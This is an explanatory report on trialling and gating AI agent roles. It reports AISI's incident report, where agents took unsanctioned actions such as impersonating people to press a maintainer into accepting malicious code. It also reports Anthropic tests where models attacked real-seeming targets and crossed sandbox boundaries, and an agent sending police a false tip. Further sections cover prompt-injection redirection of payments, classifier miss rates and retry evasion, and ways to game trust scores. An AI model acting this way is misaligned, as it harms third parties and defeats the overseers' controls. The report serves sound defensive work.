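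AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, one agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project's code, then posed as several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. No agent escaped the sandbox, and AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

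Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

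AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cybersecurity tests. Staff must justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

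Each cause calls for a different precaution before a trial. The harness can catch a misconfigured boundary by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox each time it creates a role, which takes seconds. Catching access that is too broad requires someone to list everything that each permitted service can do, which is practical for each type of role but not for each individual role. Finding an unknown flaw requires longer attacks on the sandbox itself, repeated when the software or the model changes. These attacks will miss some flaws, so a second, independent layer of network control is still worth adding.

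### Simulated and live trials

A trial should show how a role will behave with real authority while limiting the harm it can do. Simulated tools and invented data are the safest option, but they may give misleading results.

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests in which a hacking exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake, so it's unclear how often these models would act this way against a real target. The rates may also be too high because the software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour.

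A simulation can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic's earlier tests hadn't led it to expect misconduct this severe, and the company considers it an open research problem to build tests that represent how a model behaves in real use.

Making a simulation more realistic may not solve this. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from various points, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company, but it attacked much less often when the experimenters added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

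A role's instructions should state what it may do, whether or not the trial is simulated. Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may treat real systems as part of a simulation. Telling the invoice checker that its trial is only an exercise carries the same risk.

A trial should also include a task that the role can't complete. In simulated coding work that required crossing a sandbox boundary, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A trial with only solvable tasks might not have revealed these differences. For the invoice checker, the harness could plant an invoice whose order is in a folder outside the grant. The checker should report the order as missing rather than search for it outside the grant.

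Live access avoids the problem of realism, but some of its effects are permanent. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through a police department's website claiming that it might have information about a homicide. The police can't know that such a message came from a test, even though submitting a form can seem minor to whoever writes the sandbox's rules.

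Several arrangements fall between a full simulation and full access:

| Trial setting | What the role can show | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented data and simulated tools | Whether it follows instructions and stays within its limits | It may behave differently with real systems |
| A copy of real data | How it handles untidy invoices and missing orders | The copy can leak or go out of date |
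| Read-only access to live data | How it copes with changing records and service failures | Data can leak, and heavy use can slow the service |
| Live data with staged writes | Which messages and changes it would make | A reviewer may release a bad one |
| Live writes under a small cap | How it handles replies and other consequences | Harm up to the cap |

Invented data suits a tool that the company has never used. Anthropic recommends invented data for connectors from outside its reviewed directory, because the owner of a remote tool can change it after a customer has approved it. A copy of real data gives better evidence about the role. If the company removes bank details from the copy, though, the trial can't show whether the checker would notice an invoice with a fraudulently changed account number. Replacing each real account number with an invented one, used consistently throughout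 the copy, would keep that test possible.

Read-only access stops an agent from changing records but not from leaking their contents, so a read-only trial needs egress limits as strict as any other trial's. Cowork has a useful middle setting for folders that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The harness should still keep a copy of the originals, since an agent that can edit a file may be able to replace everything in it.

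With staged writes, the harness puts each proposed change or message in a holding area instead of carrying it out. Suppose the checker drafts a query to a supplier at 14:00, the supplier corrects the invoice at 14:20, and a clerk releases the query at 14:30. By then the query is out of date. The harness can prevent this by saving the version number of each record that a draft relies on, and releasing the draft only if those numbers haven't changed. The harness should also return an accurate status to the agent, such as "queued", because otherwise the agent may plan its next steps as if the supplier had received the message. Staging can't show how the checker would handle the supplier's reply.

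A role that exists for only an hour has no time to go through all five settings. The harness could test the checker for a few minutes on invented invoices, including the one with the missing order, and then let it do the whole job on a copy of March's records. The checker's only output is a report, which the harness can hold until somebody accepts it. A role like this may never need live access, but a role that has to negotiate with suppliers can't be properly tested without it.

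## Checking each tool call before it runs

A role can stay inside its sandbox, use only the tools on its list and still do serious harm. The invoice checker is fairly safe because it only reads. The accounts office's payment agent, however, has to use the payment tool. A call that pays a supplier may differ from one that pays a thief only in the account number, so a gate that protects payments has to check the arguments of every call just before the call runs.

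### A permitted tool and the wrong recipient

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examines what happens without such a gate in two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and in the payments company Stripe's toolkit for agents. When a model requests a tool in LangChain, the framework looks up the tool's name, checks that the arguments have the right form and runs the call. This check doesn't catch an attacker's account number, because it has the right form too. In one test, the model's output was scripted to include a call redirecting a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. Because the call was scripted, the test doesn't measure how often a model would make such a call.

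A payment agent can take an account number from a stranger's email and send money to that account with the company's permission, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

A related test measured how often 27 models attempted such a call when the injected text presented it as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models averaged 60% and the 15 flagship models 19%, though some models in both groups had high rates. If a parent agent chooses a small model for a child to save money, the child's calls therefore need a gate at least as strict as they would with a larger model.

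The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against a policy that the operator has written:

- The policy must list the tool.
- Each restricted argument, such as an account number, must be on an approved list.
- An amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
- A call that could do harm if repeated needs an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeat.

ScopeGate denies everything else, including any call that causes an error in the gate. An early version denied payments above the ceiling but let through one whose amount was "NaN" (not a number), because NaN is not greater than anything. The corrected version denied all 48 prepared attacks. It also denied all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each denial and try again over 40 rounds.

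ScopeGate's policy must not come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, injected text that changes the account number in a tool call could also add that number to the approved list.

### One payment through AgentCap

An approved list can confirm that an account belongs to a supplier, but not that anyone wanted to pay that supplier today. AgentCap, the system whose delegated tokens can only narrow, checks more of the circumstances before it issues a token at all. Suppose the manager tells the payment agent to pay Alder Paper $1,240 for an invoice, and the company's supplier register lists Alder Paper's bank account. The agent proposes the payment and declares its purpose as paying a bill. AgentCap's policy engine then checks seven conditions in order, shown here with the settings from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example policy for a bank:

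1. AgentCap has not already cut the agent off for suspicious behaviour.
2. The payment tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. The recipient's account number comes from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows payments for the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls when AgentCap denies its requests, is at least 0.8.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for reading the account balance in the same session.
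7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that permits one payment within 30 seconds. The agent presents the token with the call, and a separate gateway checks its signature, expiry time and remaining uses, along with the agent's identity. The gateway also confirms that the token covers this action on this resource and that nobody has revoked it. This second check catches changes since the first. A hijacked agent can't save the token for the next day or use it to pay twice.

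Some of these conditions are weaker than they look. The model supplies the purpose, so a hijacked agent can also enter "paying a bill". A token for reading the balance proves that the agent was allowed to read it, but not that it did so or that the account holds enough money. The condition on the recipient's account number provides most of the protection against a redirected payment.

AgentCap checks the recipient's account number when it issues the token, but the token doesn't record the recipient, and the gateway later checks only the action and the resource. The protection therefore depends on AgentCap's trusted wrapper sending the tool exactly the arguments that the engine approved. An operator who didn't want to rely on the wrapper could include a hash of the arguments in the signed token.

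### Tracing where an argument came from

Surapani and colleagues separate two questions that a gate has to answer together: who passed authority to the agent, and where the content behind the proposed action came from. AgentCap's origin check addresses the second question for selected arguments. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and fields that the company's own software fills in. Free text from emails and documents is untrusted. AgentCap records which values arrived from each source. If *S*(*v*) is the set of sources in which value *v* appeared and *T* is the set of trusted sources, the rule amounts to

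allow(*v*) ⇔ *S*(*v*) ∩ *T* ≠ ∅.

A value may therefore appear in a hostile email as long as it also appears somewhere trusted. For the payment agent, with the supplier register marked as trusted and only the recipient protected, the check would work out as follows:

| Situation | Where the account number appears | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pays a registered supplier's invoice | Register and invoice | Allowed |
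| An invoice announces a new bank account | Invoice only | Denied |
| Injected text redirects the payment to another supplier that the agent has looked up | Register and injected text | Allowed |
| A registered supplier inflates the amount on its invoice | Register and invoice | Allowed |

The denial in the second row will sometimes block payment to an honest supplier that has changed banks. This is acceptable because false changes of bank details are a common form of invoice fraud, and staff can confirm a real change and update the register. The agent must not be able to edit the register, or an attacker could have it add an account and then pay it.

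The last two rows are gaps. The origin check confirms that the company knows the account, but not that the account belongs with this invoice. The example bank policy checks only the recipient, so a dishonest supplier could ask for ten times the agreed price. The gate could close both gaps by looking up the order and comparing its supplier and amount with the payment. A ceiling like ScopeGate's could at least limit the loss.

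### What AgentCap's evaluation measured

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap on the AgentDojo test suite, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs for each model.

| Model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |

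The losses amount to three and seven of the 97 ordinary tasks. During attacks, the agents completed about as many of the users' tasks as before. On a second suite, InjecAgent, attack success fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4. The checks take almost no time. Issuing a token took a median of 0.07 milliseconds and verifying it took 0.08, and every check measured took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

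Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some aimed only to make the agent write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. Some changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, and others delivered a protected value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran behind the same gate with the same gaps, so the absence of successful attacks against it reflects both the model's behaviour and AgentCap. Even if all 949 runs were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3%.

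The attackers also didn't adapt to the defence. Someone who knew the policy could look for an unlabelled field and put the account number there. Each configuration ran only once, so the results don't show how much they vary between runs.

The way the policies were written is another reason to expect worse results elsewhere. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one by hand for each of AgentDojo's settings, using the descriptions of its tools and its user tasks, and didn't change them once the tests began. They included no rules aimed at particular attacks, but they could see the user tasks in advance. A company doesn't have a complete list of its users' future tasks, so its policy will sometimes omit a valid purpose or a trusted source, and the gate will then block legitimate work.

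Hand-written policies can contradict themselves too. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for such errors before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a token for deletion and another prohibited combining that token with deletion.

AgentCap's policies describe tools, which is an advantage for roles created at runtime. An operator can write careful rules for the payment tool once, and they apply to any role that receives the tool, including one a model has just created.

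### Policies that a model writes during the task

An operator may not have time to write rules for every tool, and the right limits on an argument often depend on the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy from the user's request and update it as the agent learns more. Software then checks each call against the current policy and denies any call that no rule allows.

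In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the posting tool to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which may lead the model to propose letting the agent send email.

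Progent separates safe updates from risky ones with a solver, a program that can settle whether any possible call satisfies one set of rules but not another. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Limiting the posting tool to one name passes this test. Adding the tools for reading and posting fails it, as does adding permission to send email, so both additions need approval. The solver can't distinguish the useful addition from the malicious one, but it prevents either from happening unnoticed. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

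With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test, to represent a careless user, so the guarantee against unapproved expansion did not contribute to the result. The protection came from a model that usually wrote sensible policies and from software that enforced them. The first policy alone, with no updates, held attack success to 2.5%. Denying every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of the automatic settings. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero.

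Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on their 949 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. It stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but agents completed only 68% of ordinary tasks and 60% of tasks under attack, compared with 78% and 75% under AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. Shi and colleagues had found little drop in task completion in their own tests. The comparison also favours AgentCap because its authors could see the benchmark's tasks when they wrote their policies, while Progent had to generate its policies at runtime.

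Progent (Shi et al.) assumes that the user's request is honest and bases the first policy on it. This assumption fails for a spawned role, because a child agent's request comes from its parent, which may have read a hostile email. The harness should therefore generate the child's first policy from the human's original request and treat anything the parent adds as an expansion. Progent also lets an operator add fixed rules that a generated policy can't override. A company could write strict rules for payments by hand and let the model write the rules for search and reading tools.

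### When the gate asks a person

All these gates sometimes need a decision that no rule can make, and the system then usually asks the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. A careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The decline in attention is more worrying because users may miss a rare harmful request.

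*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't mean that knowing about incidents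 makes people careless. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check fewer of the agents' requests.

The respondents described their own habits and don't represent developers in general, so the percentages are rough. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a person who approves calls will catch a bad one. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. A payment request could give people something similarly concrete to check by showing the account number, where the agent found it, and the amount on the original order. But this will help only if the requests are rare enough for people to read them.

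### Reviewing only what can't be undone or bounded

L3M, Amazon's agent harness, reduces the number of requests by selecting calls for review based on what would happen if they were wrong. By default, it reviews a call only if it can't undo the call's effects and no capability token limits in advance what the call can reach.

| Call | Can L3M undo it? | Does a token bound it? | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
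| Edit a file in the agent's own folder | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes | No |
| Publish code to a named server | No | Yes | No |
| Run a shell command | No | No | Yes |

L3M works out a tool's category from the kinds of access its code uses, so declaring a tool harmless isn't enough to have it categorized that way. L3M won't start if a tool's effects are declared easier to undo than its access allows.

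When a call needs review, a second model, usually a smaller one, first reads the call and the agent's stated reason and judges whether the call is safe. It can also suggest an alternative, such as using the built-in file search instead of a shell command. The agent may accept the suggestion, withdraw the call or defend it for one more round. A person decides only if the two models still disagree. If nobody is present, L3M rejects the call by default.

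Eisenach and colleagues measured the overhead of review on the 37 command-line tasks from their test of self-written programs, again with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The reviewer checked only shell commands, which made up a quarter of all tool calls, and eventually judged about 90% of those commands safe. The agent switched to an unreviewed tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in 2%. The models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed calls, so a person would have had to decide on about 0.6% of all tool calls.

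Each review added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. Overall, the system made roughly 85% more model calls and processed 50% more text. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts stayed at about 42%, and any differences were too small to be meaningful with 37 tasks. Removing the shell would have avoided the reviews but reduced that share to 27%.

These tests measure the drawbacks of review but not its benefit, because the tasks were ordinary work without planted attacks. When the reviewer objected to a call and the agent defended it, the reviewer accepted the call in about nine in ten of these second rounds. It is unclear why. The agent may have supplied a missing fact, or it may have persuaded the reviewer, a weaker model, to drop a sound objection. Eisenach and colleagues treat the review as an additional defence and rely on the tokens for the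 real boundary.

Bank transfers are hard to reverse, but the rule would let them run without review if a token limited the payment tool to registered suppliers and $2,000 per transfer. This makes sense only if the company could afford to lose the money. The token would also have to limit the total, since a hijacked agent could send $2,000 a hundred times.

### Leaving approval to a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each risky call. According to Soldani, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads run without a check, as do edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and requests to spawn a child agent go to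 the classifier, unless the user has set a narrow rule that already allows them.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the same model considers the call again with step-by-step reasoning, and this second answer decides. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send private data out:

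| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure and also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

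When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is available. This limit matters because each retry gives the agent another chance to get past the classifier. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks an action once will tend to block it again.

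Anthropic and Amazon disagree about what the reviewing model should read. Amazon's L3M reviewer considers the agent's reasons. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad call and keeps injected text in a tool's output from reaching the classifier directly. The classifier also caught less real overstepping when it read the agent's messages and the tools' outputs. Anthropic has better evidence for its choice, though the two companies haven't tested their reviewers on the same calls.

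Because the classifier doesn't see the tools' outputs, it can't determine where the account for a payment came from if the user never named one. The agent may have found it in the supplier register, copied it from a hostile invoice or made it up. AgentCap's origin check can distinguish these cases, but AgentCap can't detect when a shell command is more drastic than the user intended. A harness could use fixed rules for payments and a classifier for open-ended tools such as the shell, but nobody has tested this combination.

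Auto mode has two extra checks for child agents. Inside a child's conversation, the parent's instruction looks like a user request, so the classifier there could mistake it for human approval. The classifier therefore checks the task when the parent delegates it, while the user's actual request is still visible, and can refuse it. When the child finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the child read hijacked it. This second check only adds a warning to the child's report, so the parent can ignore the warning and act on a bad result.

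Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off approvals altogether, and doesn't consider it a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. For the payment tool, a 17% miss rate would be far too high without other limits. Fixed rules should first restrict the recipient and the amount, and the classifier should be an additional check.

### A stricter gate during the trial

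A new role has no track record, so its gate should block more calls at first, even if that means more false alarms. Operators can already make some of these systems stricter. For example, they can set Progent to deny every request for wider permissions and L3M to review every call. Claude Code's classification process is fixed, so an operator who wanted only the fast filter would have to build a similar classifier. The amounts below are invented.

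| Setting | During the trial | After a good trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the recipient's account number | A trusted source | A trusted source |
| Largest payment | $50 | $2,000 |
| Requests for wider permissions | Deny all of them | Send them to a person |
| Calls that L3M reviews | Every call | Only calls it can neither undo nor bound |
| A classifier like Claude Code's | Fast filter alone | Both stages |

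Anthropic's error rates suggest that in a trial with 40 harmless calls, the stricter classifier, which uses the fast filter alone, would wrongly block three or four. Both stages together would wrongly block only one call across about six such trials, but they would miss 17% of real overstepping, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone. The stricter setting is therefore worth using for a short trial, but the extra blocks would be tiresome over months of work. The origin check on recipients stays the same throughout, because good behaviour on legitimate invoices is no evidence that an agent will resist a fraudulent one.

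Reviewing every call is practical only for small trials. If each review took 8.6 seconds, reviewing 20 order lookups would take about three minutes, but reviewing 300 would take 43 minutes of the invoice checker's one-hour lifetime. L3M has no setting that exempts only read-only calls, but another harness could let lookups run without review and still review every change, message and payment.

Claude Code's manual mode would suit a trial because it requires approval by default for any command that no rule covers. But a child of a session in auto mode also runs in auto mode, so an operator has to apply the stricter settings deliberately. Sessions that a program starts through Anthropic's developer kit begin in manual mode, so a harness could run its trials in those sessions and answer the approval requests with its own rules.

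If the gate stops an agent at its first denied call, the operator never learns whether the agent would have reported the problem or looked for a way around it. A trial reveals more if the gate denies the call, gives the agent the reason and lets it continue inside the sandbox, while the harness records every proposed call, including the denied ones. The record should also distinguish a forbidden payment from a harmless call that the filter blocked by mistake, or a role could fail its trial because of the gate's errors. None of these systems' evaluations tightened the gate for a trial and relaxed it afterwards, so how much stricter it should be during a trial is still a guess.

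## Promotion and demotion on evidence

A trial leaves a record of what a role did, what the gate refused and what people had to correct. Somebody then has to decide whether that record justifies a promotion, such as an extra tool, a higher payment limit or less frequent review. The invoice checker may never need a promotion, because it only writes a report. But the accounts office might create another role that drafts queries to suppliers about the discrepancies in that report. A clerk would read every draft at first, and would want the role promoted so that they could stop doing so.

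### Ladders of authority

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) defines three modes of work. In shadow mode, the system records an agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, the system can deliver the output, and a person reviews every result. In production mode, the operator's policy sets how much a person reviews. In shadow mode, the clerk would keep writing the real queries while the role drafted its own, and the harness would compare the two sets.

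CHAP's sample promotion check looks at the record of one version of an agent over a set period. It requires that:

- the agent completed a minimum number of tasks
- it caused no critical incidents and broke no policies
- people corrected or rejected no more than a set share of its output
- it declined tasks about as often as the operator expected
- a person with the right authority signs off

The condition on declined tasks sets a minimum as well as a maximum, because a role that never declines may be guessing when an order is missing. CHAP also records whether each correction kept the agent's intent. If the clerk only softens the wording of a query, the role was right to raise it but worded it badly. If the clerk replaces the query because the invoice was correct, the role misjudged the invoice, which is a much stronger reason to refuse promotion. Shahid and colleagues leave the thresholds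 to the operator, and their protocol is still a draft.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assigns an autonomy level to each skill instead of to the agent as a whole. At the lowest level, "shadow", the agent only drafts. At the second, "assist", a person approves each draft before it takes effect. At the third, the agent acts alone while a person checks a sample of its work, and at the fourth, people only audit the work afterwards. For example, a sales agent may assess potential customers with full autonomy but only draft contract terms.

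The levels are stored in the same files as the agents' instructions, but no language model can write to the fields that hold them. Only a person can raise a level, while a simple program may lower one after a severe decline in results. When the agent acts, code outside the model reads the level from a verified copy of the file, so an agent could not raise its own level by altering its working copy. Larsen and Moghaddam present this as a position for debate and give no measurements. They leave open how ordinary results should raise or lower a skill's level.

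*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) applies a similar idea to tools. Its model, AgentToolMO, is for telephone networks in which one company's agents use another's tools. A new tool starts in a learning state and becomes trusted after a minimum period with few enough anomalies. If it later misbehaves, it can move from trusted to monitored, restricted, revoked and finally deregistered.

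| | CHAP | Agentic Company OS | AgentToolMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What earns the promotion | One version of an agent | A skill | A tool |
| Steps up | Shadow, trial, production | Shadow, assist, sampled checks, full autonomy | Learning, trusted |
| Who promotes | A person, once the record passes | A person | Software, but an operator must approve any move up from restricted or revoked |
| Who demotes | An authorized participant | A person or a simple program | Software, one step at a time, or an operator |

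Automatic promotion may be necessary in a network with too many tools for people to assess. It would be a poor way to grant a payment tool, because a low anomaly count may only mean that nothing difficult came up.

### Who may certify the record

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) compares a new agent to a new employee, who starts with limited or reversible work and gains responsibility through a sustained record. An agent may ask for more authority, and its recorded behaviour counts as evidence, but it can't decide whether the evidence is enough. Acceptable sources include protected logs, hidden tests, adversarial tests and human review, all of which must be outside the agent's control.

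For the same reason, the parent's praise for its child's work shouldn't count towards promotion. The accounts assistant wrote the supplier-query role and could finish its own task faster if the child had more authority.

Shajari also defines which changes need a promotion decision. If *Q*(*A*) is the set of requests that authority *A* permits, a change from *A* to *A*′ needs one whenever

*Q*(*A*′) \ *Q*(*A*) ≠ ∅,

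which means that the agent could make at least one request it couldn't make before. This covers exchanges as well as additions. A role that gives up the order database and receives external email has no more tools than before, but it can now do something new. A pure reduction needs no evidence.

Promotion can expand a role's permissions only up to its ceiling, however good its record. Raising the ceiling is a separate decision for whoever set it. Under attenuation, a promoted child role must also stay within its parent's grant.

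### AgentCap's trust score

Some systems turn the record into a number. AgentCap, whose tokens and gate earlier sections described, gives each agent a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. After a normal call the score becomes

*t*′ = *t* + 0.01 (1 − *t*),

and after an anomaly it becomes

*t*′ = 0.7 *t*.

An anomaly is either a call that the gate denied or a completed call that the surrounding software marked as abnormal. The agent's score starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56 after one anomaly, 0.392 after a second and 0.274 after a third. The agent loses its authority to write after the second anomaly. After the third, AgentCap revokes everything and confines the agent to a sandbox.

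Recovery is much slower. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent at 0.56 needs *n* normal calls, where

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20.

In the example policy for a bank, a payment requires a score of at least 0.8, so one anomaly stops an agent from paying anyone until it has made 79 normal calls. A long clean record gives little protection, because even an agent with a score of almost 1 falls to about 0.7 after one anomaly and needs 41 calls to recover.

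The starting score is the weakest part of this design for roles created at runtime. A new agent starts at the score that payments require, so it is trusted until it misbehaves. If each spawned agent gets its own score, a parent can also replace a child at 0.274 with a new one at 0.8. An operator who wants a trial could start new roles below 0.8 and attach the score to the role, so that a replacement inherits it.

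The score also gives all normal calls equal weight. A payment agent at 0.56 could regain its right to pay by looking up the account balance 79 times. An agent that misbehaved once in every 80 calls would recover before each new violation and never reach the sandbox. An honest agent that tries to pay a supplier whose bank account is new gets the same penalty as a hijacked one, because the gate denies both.

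Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of starting score, rates and thresholds. The number of anomalies needed to trigger the sandbox ranged from 1 to 10, and the one legitimate request in each trial always went through. The trials show how the settings affect how quickly an agent is contained. They don't test whether an agent with a high score is safer than one with a low score, which an operator would need to know before promoting an agent.

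### SAFEFLOW's probability estimate

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, base promotion on an estimate of how often an agent behaves properly. They give each agent a numbered level, with lower numbers for agents that may handle more sensitive information. Each of the agent's last 100 operations counts as a success or a violation. With α and β both starting at 1, a success adds its weight to α and a violation adds its weight to β. The estimated probability of good behaviour is then

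*P* = α / (α + β).

An agent can move up one level when *P* exceeds a threshold such as 0.98.

Starting α and β at 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every rate of good behaviour as equally likely before any evidence arrives. If every operation has a weight of 1, 48 clean operations give *P* = 49/50 = 0.98, and one more exceeds the threshold. But *P* is only the average of the rates that remain plausible, and the agent's true rate could be lower. An agent that violates policy in 6% of its operations would still complete 48 of them cleanly about one time in 20, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 6%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 2%, an operator would need 148 clean operations.

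One violation in the last 100 operations gives *P* = 100/102, which is still slightly above 0.98. SAFEFLOW demotes an agent immediately after a violation, but the score alone could then justify promoting it again straight away. A waiting period after each demotion would prevent this.

The weights are meant to make sensitive work count for more. An operation on information at level *s* has weight

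*w*(*s*) = *c* · e^(−*ks*),

where the operator chooses *c* and *k*. This has an awkward consequence, because an agent can't see information more sensitive than its own level allows. Suppose *k* is 1 and *c* is 10, and each agent handles only information at its own level. An agent at level 3 needs 97 clean operations to reach 0.98, while an agent at level 1 needs only 14 to gain access to the most sensitive information of all. A smaller *c* would make the last step harder, but an agent at level 3 could then never collect enough weight within 100 operations. Sensitive work may well be more informative, but giving one operation a weight of 3.7 doesn't turn it into 3.7 independent tests.

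A trusted verifier, which Li and colleagues build from a large reasoning model, makes the final decision and reviews the agent's history. The protection is therefore limited by how well that model recognizes violations, since any violation it misses counts as a success.

### How long a trial has to be

Simple arithmetic gives a minimum length for a trial. If a role fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tasks, it completes them all without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which for small rates is close to

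*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, if a role completes *n* independent trial runs without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the role fails once, the bound rises to about 4.75/*n*, so the trial has to be more than 50% longer to support the same claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks with no failures | Tasks with one failure | Time for a clean trial at ten tasks a day |
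| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 6 days |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 300 days |

A strict test also rejects good roles. If the operator requires 300 tasks without a single failure, a role that fails once in 1,000 tasks will miss the standard 26% of the time, although it is ten times better than the standard demands. It is fairer to extend the trial after one minor failure, by an amount the operator has to set before the trial starts. An operator who instead keeps extending a trial until the figures look acceptable will eventually promote a bad role.

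The rule also requires independent tasks, which a single run rarely provides. The invoice checker might compare 300 invoices in an hour, but if it misreads one supplier's layout it will probably misread all of that supplier's invoices. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters with the formula

effective *n* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the total number of results, *m* the number in each run, and ρ the correlation between results from the same run. Ten runs of 30 invoices with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 77 independent results, so a clean record gives a bound of about 4% instead of 1%. If one bad instruction can ruin a whole run, ρ is close to 1 and the 300 results are worth only ten. The bound is then about 26%.

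### Pooling the records of short-lived roles

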